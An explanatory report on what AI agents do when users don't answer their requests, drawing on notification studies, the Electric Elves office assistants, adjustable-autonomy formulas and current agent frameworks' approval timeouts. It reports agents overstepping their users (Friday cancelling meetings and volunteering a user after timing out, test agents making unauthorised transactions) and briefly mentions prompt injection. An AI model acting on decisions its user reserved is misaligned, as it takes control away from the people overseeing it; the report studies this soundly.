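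The last column shows that people reported missing more than a fifth of the alerts that their phones played aloud. They reported missing fewer when the phone was silent, but this doesn't mean that silent alerts are easier to notice. The question covered only notifications that the person had eventually handled, and someone could have noticed an alert because she was already looking at her phone.

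This doesn't prove that vibration itself makes people respond faster. People choose the setting, and they probably choose vibration when the phone is in a pocket and sound when it's across the room. Forcing every phone to vibrate might therefore not speed up responses.

People still look at their phones after muting them. In *Investigating Mobile Users’ Ringer Mode Usage and Attentiveness and Responsiveness to Communication* (2015), Chang and Tang found that people were less likely to attend to a notification at once when the phone gave no signal, but no less responsive to the ones they did attend to. Shih (2020) reports from the same work that people attended to their phones about as often overall whether or not the phones were silent, because owners of silent phones checked them spontaneously. Muting mostly removes the sender's say in when the owner looks.

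For a request that can wait, this hardly matters. For the airline seat with its ten-minute hold, an average of 7 minutes 20 seconds sounds just good enough, but an average hides the long delays, and unlocking a phone is not the same as reading a request. In one group of 20 phone users, according to Pielot, Vradi and Park (2018), in *Dismissed! A Detailed Exploration of How Mobile Phone Users Handle Push Notifications*, people clicked on 60% of notifications within ten minutes. By that standard the agent would lose the seat about two times in five, and a meeting is worse than an average moment. (Someone at the wheel of a partly automated car has seconds, so none of these delays would be tolerable there.)

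Agents may also get a worse response than these figures, most of which describe messages from other people. Participants in the 2014 study often answered quickly because a friend or partner expected it, and people probably don't feel rude for ignoring a spreadsheet agent. Pielot, Vradi and Park analysed 794,525 notifications that 278 people in Spain received in 2016. People went on to open the app for 64% of individual messages, but for only 16% of notifications from apps that don't connect people with each other. They saw those notifications about as quickly as messages, then mostly swiped them away.

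Some of that is sensible, since the apps in that category included virus scanners and phone cleaners, whose notifications were rarely worth opening. An agent's request for a decision deserves more attention, but it appears in the same list, and a user who clears the list by habit may clear the request too.

### Does being busy make people harder to reach?

*My Phone and Me* found a weak tendency for people to see their notifications sooner when they rated their current task as more complex. They were slowest when idle, taking 9 minutes 30 seconds on average, and fastest when they were already communicating with somebody, at 47 seconds. The researchers suggest that a demanding task makes people more alert. Another possibility is that idle people have put their phones down.

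This finding is compatible with the Sidekick participants' inability to read a line of text while adding, because they were trying not to stop. A phone owner who interrupts her work to unlock the screen has noticed the alert, but her work suffers. A strong enough signal can often reach a busy person by pulling her away from her task, and designers disagree about when that is worth doing.

### Quiet requests or strong ones

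*Calm Agent*, a November 2026 position paper by Jin and colleagues, argues for making agents unobtrusive. It draws on the older idea of calm technology, that information should stay at the edge of a person's attention until she needs it. In their desktop prototype, Orvlet, each running task shrinks to a small labelled pill at the side of the screen. If nothing needs attention, the pill fades to half-transparent after three seconds. The user can glance at it, pause the task or open a small card with more controls without rereading a conversation.

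The case for quiet agents is that notifications distract people even when they ignore them. In *The Attentional Cost of Receiving a Cell Phone Notification*, Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert (2015) found that a phone alert alone significantly disrupted performance on another task. They point out that a short buzz can make the mind wander. An agent that buzzes 30 times a day could take up much of the attention it was meant to free. Pu and colleagues' interviewees also wanted quiet. One predicted that people would react to a prominent suggestion with "don't tell me what to do".

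But those interviewees were talking about optional suggestions, and Orvlet's examples are background music, clocks, share prices and the popularity of a software project. Missing any of these for an hour does no harm. Jin and colleagues include timely notice of necessary interventions in their criteria, but they ran no user study, so there's no evidence yet on whether people notice Orvlet's questions in time.

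*DroidRetriever* (Bian, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks things up across several phone apps and uses a stronger signal. When it reaches a sensitive or risky screen, such as one for a payment or personal information, it pauses, vibrates the phone and shows a notification. In the paper's example, a woman at a shopping mall starts the agent and puts her phone away. The phone vibrates when a delivery app requires a login. She logs in and hands control back to the agent.

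Vibration is a reasonable choice, given the phone studies. But the researchers' comparison with other agents measured things such as completion time, workload and result quality, not how quickly people responded to a vibration. Participants intervened in about a third of the tasks, and in most of the interventions the researchers classified, they corrected errors they had noticed themselves.

Strong signals may also be especially disruptive when an agent sends them. In *My Phone and Me*, people found notifications most disruptive when the sender was a subordinate at work or not a person, and an agent is arguably both. They still opened 54% of the notifications they had called disruptive, usually because the content was important or useful.

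### Loud only when it matters

That suggests a compromise of keeping ordinary requests quiet and making urgent ones loud, which fits Jin and colleagues' view that a request's prominence should depend on the consequences of delay. This seems reasonable in principle, but in practice the agent will have to decide which requests are urgent.

Suppose an agent sends 100 requests a month and five of them are urgent. (These numbers are invented.) The agent recognises 90% of the urgent ones and wrongly marks 10% of the others as urgent. The user then gets

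5 × 0.9 + 95 × 0.1 = 14

loud alerts a month, and only about a third of them are urgent. After a few weeks of this she may well mute the loud ones too. Meanwhile one urgent request arrives quietly every two months. If the agent wrongly marked only 2% of ordinary requests, she would get about six loud alerts, and 70% of them would be real. Because urgent requests are rare, the compromise depends mostly on how well the agent avoids false alarms.

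To judge urgency, the agent has to know the deadline and the consequences of missing it. The deadline is often easy to find, as when an airline's website shows that a seat will be held for ten minutes. The consequences are harder to judge, because the website doesn't show that the user is flying to a wedding. An agent that has misunderstood the task will probably also misjudge the urgency and send a quiet request when the user most needs to look. Sidekick's colour rule has a similar weakness. It reacts to actions that fail repeatedly, so an agent that enters the wrong scores without any failed actions could stay green.

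The user also has to recognise the loud signal when it comes. In *I Think It's Her*, Chang, Chung and Shih (2019) studied how people guess what a phone alert is about before they look. Wrong guesses came mainly from unclear signals, too few clues and too many possible sources. Giving urgent requests their own sound should help. Chang and Su (2024) found that people made better decisions about whether to attend to notifications when they had chosen distinct alerts for them. But when the alerts came only sporadically, people forgot what the sounds meant, and their guesses were no more accurate. An alarm for rare emergencies will almost always be sporadic, so the user may not recognise it the first time it goes off.

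An agent could rely less on its own judgement by making its alerts stronger as a deadline approaches. A request with a deadline of 2:10 could appear silently at 2:00, vibrate the user's phone at 2:02 and ring it, or a colleague's, at 2:05. If she answers the first message, she doesn't get the later alerts. The agent needs to get the deadline right, but it doesn't have to decide how much the seat matters. The delays in the phone studies suggest that the stronger alerts have to start early, because a vibration at 2:09 would usually be too late. This schedule would still interrupt people over trivial things that expire soon, such as a discount code, unless they can exclude those requests.

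Another way is to adapt the signal to the user's situation. Chang and colleagues' Sidekick paper ends by suggesting that systems choose the kind of signal to suit the setting and deliver it at a convenient moment, since some participants wanted brief sounds instead of colours and others found speech unnecessary. *Didn't you see my message* (2014) collected two weeks of data from 24 people and found that simple features already available on phones, such as screen activity, the proximity sensor and the ringer mode, strongly predicted how quickly someone would attend to a message.

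In *I'll be there for you*, Dingler and Pielot (2015) used the phone habits of 42 people to predict, with close to 80% accuracy, whether they were attentive to messages. If an agent with a similar prediction found that the user probably wouldn't look at her phone in the next ten minutes, it could contact a colleague immediately instead of waiting for her to reply.

The prediction would still be wrong about one time in five, and the agent would need a fairly intimate record of when its user picks up her phone. The agent could also learn to send fewer alerts to users who keep missing them. Jin and colleagues warn that an ignored notification doesn't necessarily mean the person prefers silence.

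Even a perfect prediction of when people are available wouldn't make them available for longer. Dingler and Pielot found that people were attentive to messages for 12.1 hours a day. An agent may also be working during the other almost 12 hours, when nobody is likely to answer.

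## The Electric Elves: office assistants whose users did not answer

In 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California gave its members software assistants and soon had to work out what an assistant should do when its user didn't reply. The group named the system Electric Elves and called each assistant Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Each Friday managed one person's meetings, ordered lunch and could volunteer its user to give a talk. Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues (2002) report in *Electric Elves* that the system ran around the clock from 1 June 2000, usually with nine assistants, one per person.

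Friday tracked its user through her calendar, her computer activity, infrared signals inside the building, and a GPS receiver attached to a Palm VII, an early wireless handheld. When she seemed likely to miss a meeting, Friday gave her the choice of cancelling it, delaying it or letting the others start without her. The options appeared in a dialog box on her workstation or went to her handheld or mobile phone. If she answered, Friday sent her decision to the other participants.

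Friday asked for a decision and not just permission, but an absent user could miss the question in the same way. A stalled Friday could keep a room full of people waiting, whereas a coding agent that stalls overnight mostly wastes its own user's time.

### Waiting forever, then waiting five minutes

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the first version of Friday, which learned from its user. Friday recorded roughly a dozen facts about each situation and what the user wanted done, then built a decision tree, a set of branching rules for choosing an action. It also asked whether the user wanted it to make that kind of decision alone in future. It used the answers to learn a second tree, which determined when it had to ask the user.

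When Friday had to ask its user for a decision, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Users sometimes insisted on making a decision themselves and then couldn't be reached when it was due, so Friday kept waiting while their colleagues sat in the meeting room.

As with the airline seat, waiting became harmful once the deadline had passed. The effect on her colleagues was much the same as if she had not turned up and had told no one.

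The researchers then added a time limit. If the user hadn't responded within five minutes, Friday did whatever its learned rules recommended. Performance improved, but once the system was running day and night it produced "some dramatic failures", of which Scerri and colleagues list four:

- Pynadath's Friday timed out and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give. It had asked him, received no answer and followed a rule that it had learned from too few examples.
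- Tambe's Friday also cancelled a meeting with the division director, again because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

Those delays would add up to about four hours. Friday was correctly applying a learned rule, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else. Delaying a meeting by five minutes is reasonable if someone is about to arrive, but the rule gave the thirtieth delay no larger penalty than the first. Changing the time limit wouldn't have fixed that.

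The time limit caused the cancelled research meeting and the unwanted presentation. Friday had learned to leave both decisions to the user, but after five minutes without an answer it made them itself. Its guesses were presumably good enough in many other cases, which would explain why performance improved overall.

Scerri and colleagues thought that Friday might eventually have learned to handle all this from examples, but only with a great deal of training data. Few users would tolerate so many cancelled meetings while it learned.

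### A plan for silence

They dealt with this by planning in advance for users who didn't answer. Such a plan, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy, is a sequence of steps in which an agent hands a decision to someone, takes it back, or changes its arrangements with other people to allow more time. They write H for giving the decision to the user, A for letting the agent decide, and D for changing the arrangements, which usually meant delaying the meeting. A number in brackets is a time limit in minutes.

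| Strategy | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A | Decides alone at once |
| H | Asks, then waits for as long as it takes |
| H(5)A | Asks, then decides alone if there is no answer within five minutes |
| HDA | Asks, postpones the meeting if there is no answer, then decides alone |
| HDHA | Asks, postpones the meeting, gives the user more time, then decides alone |

The original Friday followed H, and the version with the time limit followed H(5)A. A sequence ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision, so the later steps don't happen if the user answers promptly.

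Chalupsky and colleagues describe an example plan for meetings. If the user hasn't arrived five minutes before the start, Friday asks her what to do. If she still isn't there at the start, it keeps waiting. Five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without her consent. A postponement is much easier to put right than a cancellation, and she may still answer during the extra 15 minutes.

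Earlier researchers mostly didn't need such plans because they assumed that people would reply promptly when asked. LookOut, a calendar assistant that Eric Horvitz described in 1999, chose whether to act, ask or do nothing based on how likely the user was to want the action. Scerri and colleagues point out that this choice gets harder when waiting causes problems.

Assuming that people will answer is still convenient. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, describes a rule by which a system hands a case to an expert if its own expected loss is greater than the expert's plus a penalty for asking. This works if the expert answers. When the expert may be away, the agent also needs to know how likely an answer is and how much loss waiting for it will cause.

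### How long to wait

Scerri and colleagues put these considerations into a formula for the expected utility of a strategy, meaning the average value of its outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. For "ask, then decide alone at time T", in slightly simplified notation, it is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)].

The symbols have these meanings:

- t is the time since the agent asked, and T is the time limit, after which the agent decides alone.
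- EU(T) is the expected utility of using that limit.
- p(t) is the probability density of the user's response time, so p(t) dt is the chance that her answer arrives in a very short interval dt around t.
- S(T) is the chance that no answer has arrived by T.
- Q_H(t) is the expected quality of the user's decision at time t, and Q_A(T) is the expected quality of the agent's decision at time T. Quality covers both how likely a decision is to be right and how much damage it does if it is wrong.
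- W(t) is the total cost of having left the matter undecided until t, such as colleagues' wasted time.

The integral covers the cases where the user answers in time, and the other term covers the cases where she doesn't. The formula assumes the agent can decide instantly once it takes control.

According to the paper, differentiating the formula gives the best time to take the decision back. The simple rule derived here and all its numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

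Suppose the user answers at a constant rate r, so that in any short interval dt the chance of an answer, if none has come yet, is r dt. Her average response time is then 1/r. Suppose also that the qualities of the two decisions, Q_H and Q_A, don't change over time. Then p(t) = re^(−rt) and S(T) = e^(−rT), and differentiating gives

EU′(T) = e^(−rT) × [r(Q_H − Q_A) − W′(T)],

where W′(T) is the rate at which the waiting cost is growing at time T. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile while the expression in square brackets is positive. If waiting costs grow faster and faster, the best limit is the point at which

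W′(T) = r(Q_H − Q_A).

The agent should wait until the harm from waiting another minute equals the chance of an answer in that minute times the improvement an answer would bring.

Say the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 2. The waiting cost is 0.02t², with t in minutes, so it grows at a rate of 0.04t. If the user takes 20 minutes to respond on average, r is 0.05, and the rule gives

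0.04T = 0.05 × (10 − 2), so T = 10 minutes.

The chance that the user answers within that time is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. If the average response time is 80 minutes, the limit falls to 2.5 minutes and the chance of an answer falls to about 3%.

The slower user gets less time because each minute spent waiting for her is less likely to bring an answer, while the people in the meeting room lose just as much. At 80 minutes, asking her is hardly worthwhile, because it raises the expected utility from 2 to only about 2.1, before subtracting anything for the interruption.

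The limit is longer if the agent's own decision is riskier. Suppose the agent might cancel a meeting with the division director, so that its decision is worth −6 on average. The gap in quality doubles from 8 to 16, so for the user who takes 20 minutes to answer on average, the limit doubles to 20 minutes and the chance of an answer rises to 63%. A fixed five-minute limit loses little value when the agent's decision is worth 2, but a lot when it is worth −6.

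The rule also doesn't help in some cases. If the waiting cost grows at a steady rate, both sides of the equation are constant, so the agent should either decide immediately or wait indefinitely, because if it was worth waiting one minute, it is worth waiting the next. Scerri and colleagues likewise conclude that an agent that has already handed over control should leave the decision with the user when the chance of a response is constant and costs don't accelerate.

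But the chance of a response usually isn't constant, because silence is evidence that the user is away. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box on their workstation and an hour to answer on a Palm. Suppose that, as far as an agent can tell, its user is equally likely to be at her desk or to have only her Palm. After ten minutes without an answer, the chance that she is at her desk falls from 50% to about 14%, and the chance of an answer in the next minute falls from about 10% to 4%. This is a reason to stop waiting earlier than under the constant-rate rule.

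Friday tried to avoid this uncertainty by tracking where its user was, and it didn't commit to one time limit. The researchers used a Markov decision process, a method that works out the best action for each situation based on what might happen next and how likely it is. Each meeting had 2,800 situations, which differed in things such as the time, the user's location and whether Friday had already delayed the meeting. If the user walked out of her office, Friday could switch to a different plan.

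In tests of these plans, the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting. The number of situations in which Friday would ask its user rose at first, then fell. At low penalties Friday's own decisions were good enough, but at high penalties a slow reply was too risky, so it acted alone "despite its decision quality being low". This may be optimal for the team, but it is uncomfortable for human oversight, because an agent that maximises expected utility may consult its user least when time matters most, even if it is likely to get the decision wrong.

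### Buying time

Besides waiting or deciding, the agent can postpone the deadline. In the invented example, suppose the agent asks the user who takes 20 minutes on average to answer, and at the same time postpones the meeting by 15 minutes. The postponement adds 2 units of annoyance, but nobody sits in the meeting room during those 15 minutes. If she still hasn't answered by then, the agent keeps waiting up to the best time limit, and decides alone if there is still no answer.

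| Expected utility | Agent's decision worth 2 | Agent's decision worth −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 2.0 | −6.0 |
| Wait indefinitely | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Ask, then decide alone after 5 minutes | 3.3 | −2.9 |
| Ask, then decide alone at the best time | 3.7 | −0.1 |
| Ask and postpone, then wait up to the best limit and decide alone | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Postponing is the better choice in both columns, and its advantage is larger when the agent's own decision is riskier. The user has a 53% chance of answering during the extra 15 minutes. If she does, she makes the decision and nobody has waited for it.

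Postponing is more useful with some users than with others. In the column where the agent's decision is worth 2, postponing brings a benefit of about 3.3 before subtracting its cost. For a user who responds in five minutes on average, the benefit is only about 1, because she would have answered soon anyway. For one who takes 80 minutes, it is about 1.4, because she probably won't answer even with the extra time. At a cost of 2, the agent should postpone only for the user whose response time is between these two. Scerri and colleagues also found, in their own model with different cost functions, that a delay was most valuable when the chance of a response was neither very low nor very high.

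Their calculations for real types of meeting support the same conclusion. For a small meeting with the user in her office, deciding alone scored 14.8, while asking and then deciding alone scored 41.9. For a large meeting with the user as a passive participant away from the department, both strategies scored 14.6, and inserting a postponement between asking and deciding lowered the score to 7.7. The model's figures for waiting indefinitely are less believable. The score for that large meeting was about −2 × 10¹⁷, because the model assumes that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. The ranking of the strategies is therefore more useful than their exact scores.

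A single postponement isn't always enough. The researchers proved that for any number of postponements (D steps), some combination of penalties and response rates makes that number optimal. They also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, some better or faster than others. In 70% of cases, the best plan transferred control more than once. But when the penalty for waiting was very low, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and wait. When the penalty was very high, the best plan was usually for the agent to give that person a brief chance to respond and then decide alone.

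Postponing works only if somebody can move the deadline. A meeting can start later, and the agent with the airline seat could perhaps pay for a longer hold or book a refundable ticket. An agent that asks early can get some of the same benefit without a delay or an extra charge. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models people with limited time to answer agents' questions. In its model, an agent keeps working while it waits for an answer, so an answer that arrives before the agent has finished the rest of the task causes no delay.

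Postponing a meeting also does more for human oversight than choosing a better time limit, because it gives the user more time to decide, while a time limit determines when the agent takes the decision away from her. But a postponement makes her colleagues wait. Friday's user didn't have to ask them whether they minded another 15 minutes, and the delay may have been inconvenient for one of them.

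### Seven months in the office

Scerri and colleagues report that ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and that it monitored nearly 700 meetings, from fewer than 20 for some people to more than 250 for others. After Friday switched to the new method, it never repeated the four failures. It typically made only small mistakes, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

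Chalupsky and colleagues give different totals for the same system. They count 1,128 monitored meetings, of which 285 were rescheduled, 230 by agents and 55 by people. Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from counting meetings in different ways. In both papers, agents often acted alone and people still stepped in regularly.

USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) describes the kind of case the system handled well. Tambe had gone to the airport to collect a visitor and got stuck in traffic. His Friday detected from GPS data that he would be late and delayed the meeting without his doing anything. A driver cannot easily respond to a dialog box, and a short delay was easy for everyone to accept.

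The absence of repeated failures is encouraging but limited evidence for the new system, because the researchers set its penalties knowing which mistakes they wanted to prevent. Friday could not repeat its earlier failure of delaying a meeting almost 50 times, because they had given a fourth delay an infinite penalty. Wrongly cancelling a meeting also carried a large penalty. This is good engineering, but it doesn't show how the method would handle kinds of failure its designers hadn't seen. The researchers also didn't run the old and new versions side by side.

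A simpler method was enough for some decisions. Other software agents in the system held auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and had to decide when to stop waiting for bids. People took about two days on average to say whether they wanted to present. Because the circumstances hardly changed from week to week, the researchers could replace the elaborate planner with three lines of code that waited for a while and then decided. The two methods closed the bidding at similar times when compared on three past auctions. A fixed plan can therefore work well when the consequences of waiting and people's response times stay about the same. Friday's five-minute limit failed because it applied to everything from a chat with a colleague to a meeting with the director.

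The auctions also had a more forgiving default, since anyone who didn't bid was not considered. One auction closed with only four bids from nine people. In another, the winner's bid listed him as willing to present but not capable of it.

The agents changed how people behaved. Group members rarely emailed to say they would be late, because their agents did it for them. Some people began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Others disliked having their location tracked and posted on a web page. *Electric Elves: What went wrong and why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective, lists privacy among the project's main lessons.

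Users could restrict what Friday did when they didn't answer. Some forbade it to move meetings to lunchtime. Others forbade it to act alone in certain situations, such as when they were in their office at the time of a meeting and knew they would always answer. Such rules are sensible because users know things about themselves that the designers don't. But when the researchers combined everyone's rules, they had only ten, which ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 possible situations. No single user was able or willing to write that many. What Friday did when a user didn't answer therefore still depended mostly on costs and probabilities that the designers had set.

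### What the office couldn't test

The users were a small research group. Some of them, including Tambe, Pynadath and Scerri, had designed the system, so they knew why a Friday agent might do something odd and could change it. A mistake usually meant a wasted half-hour or an awkward apology to the director. DARPA, the US military research agency that paid for the project, was interested in using similar agents to keep track of soldiers, possibly on the battlefield, where either a delay or a wrong decision could get people killed.

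The method also depends on estimates of how quickly people respond, which the researchers supplied, and the plan is optimal only if those are about right. In the invented example, suppose the estimate is that the user takes 20 minutes on average when she really takes 80. The agent then waits ten minutes instead of two and a half, and its expected utility falls to about 1.1, which is less than the 2 it would have scored by deciding at once without asking her.

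The agent has no record of response times for a new user, and its record for an existing user may be out of date if that person has changed jobs. The agent could learn the rates as it goes, but it would need many requests and would get some of them wrong. The estimates also become unreliable if several agents question the same person, since each question makes a prompt answer to the others less likely. Scerri and colleagues left this for future work.

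They also assumed that when a user did answer, her answer was correct. That is fairly safe when the question is whether she will attend a meeting, because she knows her own plans and can act on them, but it is less safe elsewhere. In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) point to disaster-response simulations in which human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse, because the person saw the whole situation but lacked timely information about what individual agents were facing. They concluded that agents should neither accept nor reject human input blindly.

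In the formula, worse human decisions reduce Q_H, which shortens the best time limit. If the user's decision is no better than the agent's, the agent has no reason to wait for it. An agent could therefore be right to ignore a slow and badly informed supervisor, but an agent that overrates its own judgement would use the same calculation and stop waiting too soon.

*Improving Adjustable Autonomy Strategies for Time Critical Domains* (2009) extended the approach to cases in which the human and the agent disagree. It also allowed for actions that can be interrupted at any moment, so a user who answers late can still stop the agent after it has begun. Scerri and colleagues had similarly suggested that the agent could make reversible decisions itself and let the user undo them afterwards. Neither idea would have helped the co-workers who had already gone home because a Friday had cancelled their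 meeting.

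## What agent software does when nobody answers

The Electric Elves researchers planned for users to be away often. OpenAI's first browser agents, by contrast, wouldn't work on some websites unless the user was present. Its newer browser agent, like most current agent software, lets the user leave and pauses when it needs her. The software then needs a rule for what to do if she doesn't come back.

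### Working only while the user is there

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a document about the product's risks and safety tests, describes a trial of the model without safeguards on 100 prompts like those the company expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

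OpenAI gave Operator a safeguard called watch mode for websites where a mistake could do more harm, such as email services. In watch mode, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task on returning. ChatGPT agent, which took over Operator's functions in July 2025, also had watch mode. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the mode turned on when the agent browsed in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task.

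Watch mode detected whether the user had been active and had the right page open, but it couldn't detect whether she was paying attention. A user who scrolled occasionally during a phone call would have kept the agent running. Someone who read every step closely without touching the mouse might have counted as inactive, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it measured activity. The participants in the Sidekick experiment who overlooked the text beside their sums would probably have met both conditions.

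Even so, watch mode erred in a fairly safe direction. A user who goes to lunch with a coding agent's window in front may never get its alert. Watch mode would have paused the agent when she became inactive, so she would have lost an hour, but the agent wouldn't have been working in her bank account unsupervised.

OpenAI also listed watch mode as a safeguard for cases in which the agent should have asked for confirmation but didn't, and for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. A user who was watching could stop an action the agent had never asked about. A default for unanswered requests can't do that, because it applies only after the agent asks.

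### How often the agent asks

OpenAI also measured how often ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before an action that required it. This rate, called confirmation recall, was 91.0%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because the test wrongly marked many correct cases as failures. Recall was 100.0% for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, such as who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes communications. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the later model GPT-5.5 scored 94% on confirmations in general, 100% on financial transactions and 98% on high-stakes communications.

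These scores measure whether the agent asks, so they would be the same if no user were there to answer. OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. This is close to Operator's 92% recall on 607 test tasks, which suggests that the estimate assumes a user who sees every question and catches every mistake.

The invented example at the start of this report, in which 38% of requests got a timely answer, counted only requests that the agent had issued. With a recall of 91%, out of every 100 actions that need confirmation:

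- about 35 get a timely answer
- about 56 lead to a request that nobody answers in time
- nine go ahead without any request.

Perfect recall would stop those nine from going ahead without approval, which is well worth doing, but it would raise the number of timely answers only from 35 to 38.

Asking the user seems to prevent harm in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on simulated workplaces that OpenAI filled with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. A written policy on when to ask the user reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

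### What replaced watch mode

In June 2026, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still listed watch mode as a safeguard. The current version of the page opens with a notice that the product "is no longer available" and directs users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, and to its cloud browser. The paragraph about watch mode remains further down, so a reader who skips the notice could easily think the safeguard still applies.

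Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, had a similar rule. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* says the browser's agent would pause on sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* says Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August 2026.

The cloud browser runs on a remote computer. According to the launch version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, from July 2026, it worked only on public pages and couldn't sign in or pay for anything. It therefore couldn't get into email or bank accounts, where watch mode had mattered most.

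OpenAI has since added sign-in. The current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests tasks such as reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software. The agent can keep working after the user has closed her computer and turned off her phone. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. It asks before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that create a commitment, such as a payment, and if it gets stuck, it asks her to take over the browser. OpenAI doesn't mention watch mode or a time limit for her answer.

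The change makes sense for long tasks. ChatGPT agent usually needed 5 to 30 minutes, whereas OpenAI promises that ChatGPT Work can "stay with a project for hours", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). Few people would watch a browser for hours, and doing so would defeat the purpose of delegating the work. When Atlas came out, the software developer Simon Willison complained that its main defence against prompt injection seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times. OpenAI's head of security published a fuller account of the defences a day later.

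But the user has lost the chance to notice a mistake that the agent doesn't ask about. If the agent misreads an invoice and doesn't recognise that the next step needs confirmation, it can update the accounts while the user's phone is off. The best argument for the change is that newer models make such mistakes less often.

### From pause to time limit

Developers who build their own agents often use a framework, a set of ready-made software components. The expense claim in *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from Cloudflare, which runs software for other businesses, illustrates the usual way of handling approval. Suppose an employee has claimed $900 for a hotel.

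1. The software checks the claim, then suspends the task before processing it.
2. It stores the details. The wait can last for months without keeping an agent running, and a restart doesn't erase the request.
3. It adds the claim to a list of pending approvals.
4. After four hours, if the claim is still waiting, it sends a reminder.
5. After 24 hours, it escalates the request to a manager.
6. After seven days, it stops waiting. The developer decides whether the software then rejects the claim or escalates it again.

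Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes a similar design for a riskier request, to delete all test data from a company's live production database. A language model analyses the instruction and proposes an action. If the action looks risky, the software waits up to five minutes by default for a person to answer, and cancels the action if nobody does. Developers can set a longer limit or none.

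Temporal and Cloudflare have both designed the waiting process carefully. Temporal's timers survive a crash, and a suspended agent uses no computing power. The notifications in their examples are much cruder. Temporal's example prints its request in the terminal where the program is running, and Cloudflare's reminder and escalation only write a line to a log. This is normal in sample code, and Temporal suggests email or the messaging service Slack for real use. But if a developer copies an example and forgets to replace the notifications, the agent will wait for someone who doesn't know about the request.

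Developers can also unintentionally set what happens when nobody answers. In Cloudflare's time-limit example, the program checks whether an approval came back and stops with an error if none did. The basic expense example has no such check before the step that processes the claim. If an expired request returned an empty answer, and nothing else stopped the program, it would process a claim that nobody had approved. Developers can check for this by letting a request expire, a test that Temporal recommends for its own example.

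### Twenty-five seconds of silence

Microsoft's Agent Framework is another toolkit for building agents. During a live coding session on 10 September 2026, an audience member asked what happens if an agent requests approval and the user doesn't answer. The developer El Bruno responded with a small program in *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* (2026).

A user tells a finance assistant to buy ten Microsoft shares in a simulated trade. The framework pauses before the purchase and prompts her in the terminal for a yes or no. It repeats the prompt if she doesn't answer within five seconds. If she ignores all five prompts, the program rejects the purchase after 25 seconds.

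The program immediately approves the purchase if the user types "y" or "yes" and refuses it if the user types "n" or "no". Any other answer is invalid and uses up an attempt, so a user who typed "ok" five times would get a refusal. The program also refuses if the input fails. A refusal remains in effect for the rest of the user's instruction, and the program limits how often the model can start new rounds of approval. Without those limits, an agent could keep asking until the user gave in.

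El Bruno sums up the policy as "Silence is not consent." The retries follow the same idea, since unanswered questions do not count as approval, no matter how many are sent.

All five requests appear in the same window within 25 seconds, so they do little to reach an absent user. Someone who is away getting coffee when the first one appears will probably still be away when the last one expires. The time limits are deliberately short for a live demonstration, and El Bruno tells developers to choose ones that suit their users and the risk of the action.

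The simple model from the Electric Elves section gives an estimate of how much the time limit matters. The last two columns below assume that a user is equally likely to answer in any minute and takes 20 or 80 minutes on average. Mobilerun makes agents that operate phones, and its *Human in the loop* gives the limit as about ten minutes.

| Software | Time limit | What happens then | Chance of an answer in time, 20-minute average | 80-minute average |
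|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Bruno's Microsoft example | 25 seconds | Refuses | 2% | 0.5% |
| Temporal's database example | 5 minutes | Cancels the action | 22% | 6% |
| Mobilerun | About 10 minutes | The request expires, and the user can prompt a new one | 39% | 12% |
| Cloudflare's expense example | 7 days | Rejects or escalates, as the developer chooses | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With the shorter limits, the default would decide most cases. This is tolerable only if the default is a good one.

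### When refusing is not safe

"Silence is not consent" is a sound rule for interpreting a missing answer, but it doesn't mean that refusing is harmless. Temporal's database request can be compared with a hypothetical one from a security agent. At 3 a.m., the agent notices signs that an attacker is copying files from an employee's laptop. It asks the security manager for permission to disconnect the laptop from the company's network, but the manager is asleep.

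| If nobody answers | Delete the test data | Isolate the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The data stays, and somebody can ask again tomorrow | The attacker keeps copying files |
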